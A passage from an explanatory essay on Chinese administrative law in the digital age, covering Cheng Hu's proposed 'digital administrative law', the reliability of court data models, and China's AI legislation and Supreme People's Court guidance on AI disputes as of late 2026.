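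### Administrative law when government goes digital

Cheng Hu (2024), a judge at the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, wrote on a topic closer to Jiang's own specialism in the same journal issue as Jiang and Wang. In *数字时代的行政法*, Cheng argues that digital government conflicts with older ways of governing. He identifies five tensions: between technology and institutions, ends and means, the whole and the part, offline and online services, and development and security. He wants a "digital administrative law", joined to existing administrative law, to deal with them.

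Cheng expects change in how agencies are organised, how they act, what procedures they follow and what remedies people have. The earlier example of the grocer who lost her licence shows why each matters. If software had picked out her shop for closure, she would need to know which agency was responsible, whether an official had made the decision and how she could have answered the accusation. A court would then have to decide how to check the software's reasoning. A score from the software may not be enough to meet the regulator's burden of proof.

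Jiang would have been well placed to address such questions, but the abstract of the Digital China article mentions digital government only as one of five fields, and the ethics abstract does not mention it. On this evidence, Cheng did more than Jiang's own articles to bring Jiang's old subject into the digital age.

Courts face a similar problem when they use the technology themselves. Jia describes digital courts that run data models on their cases to check the quality of decisions and warn of risks. His conditions are that judges keep their central role, courts protect their data, and the models and algorithms are reliable.

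### AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no single AI law. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive one, and Beijing News (2026) reported on 2 November that Yang Xiangbin, a Ministry of Justice official, was still urging progress in a speech. For now, the rules come from the data laws, an amended Cybersecurity Law that covers AI, separate regulations on matters such as generative AI, and new guidance from the Supreme People's Court.

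The court published that guidance, a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, on 7 September 2026. Xinhua (2026) explains in *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* that if a company's chatbot generates content that violates someone's personal rights, the company is liable if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time. Victims of fake videos can ask for a court order to stop the material before the damage grows. So courts can act earlier than a simple contrast between slow law and quick ethics suggests. But Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor in Hangzhou, points out in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the opinion gives no uniform answer on whether copyright protects AI-generated works, or whether training a model on other people's works infringes their rights.
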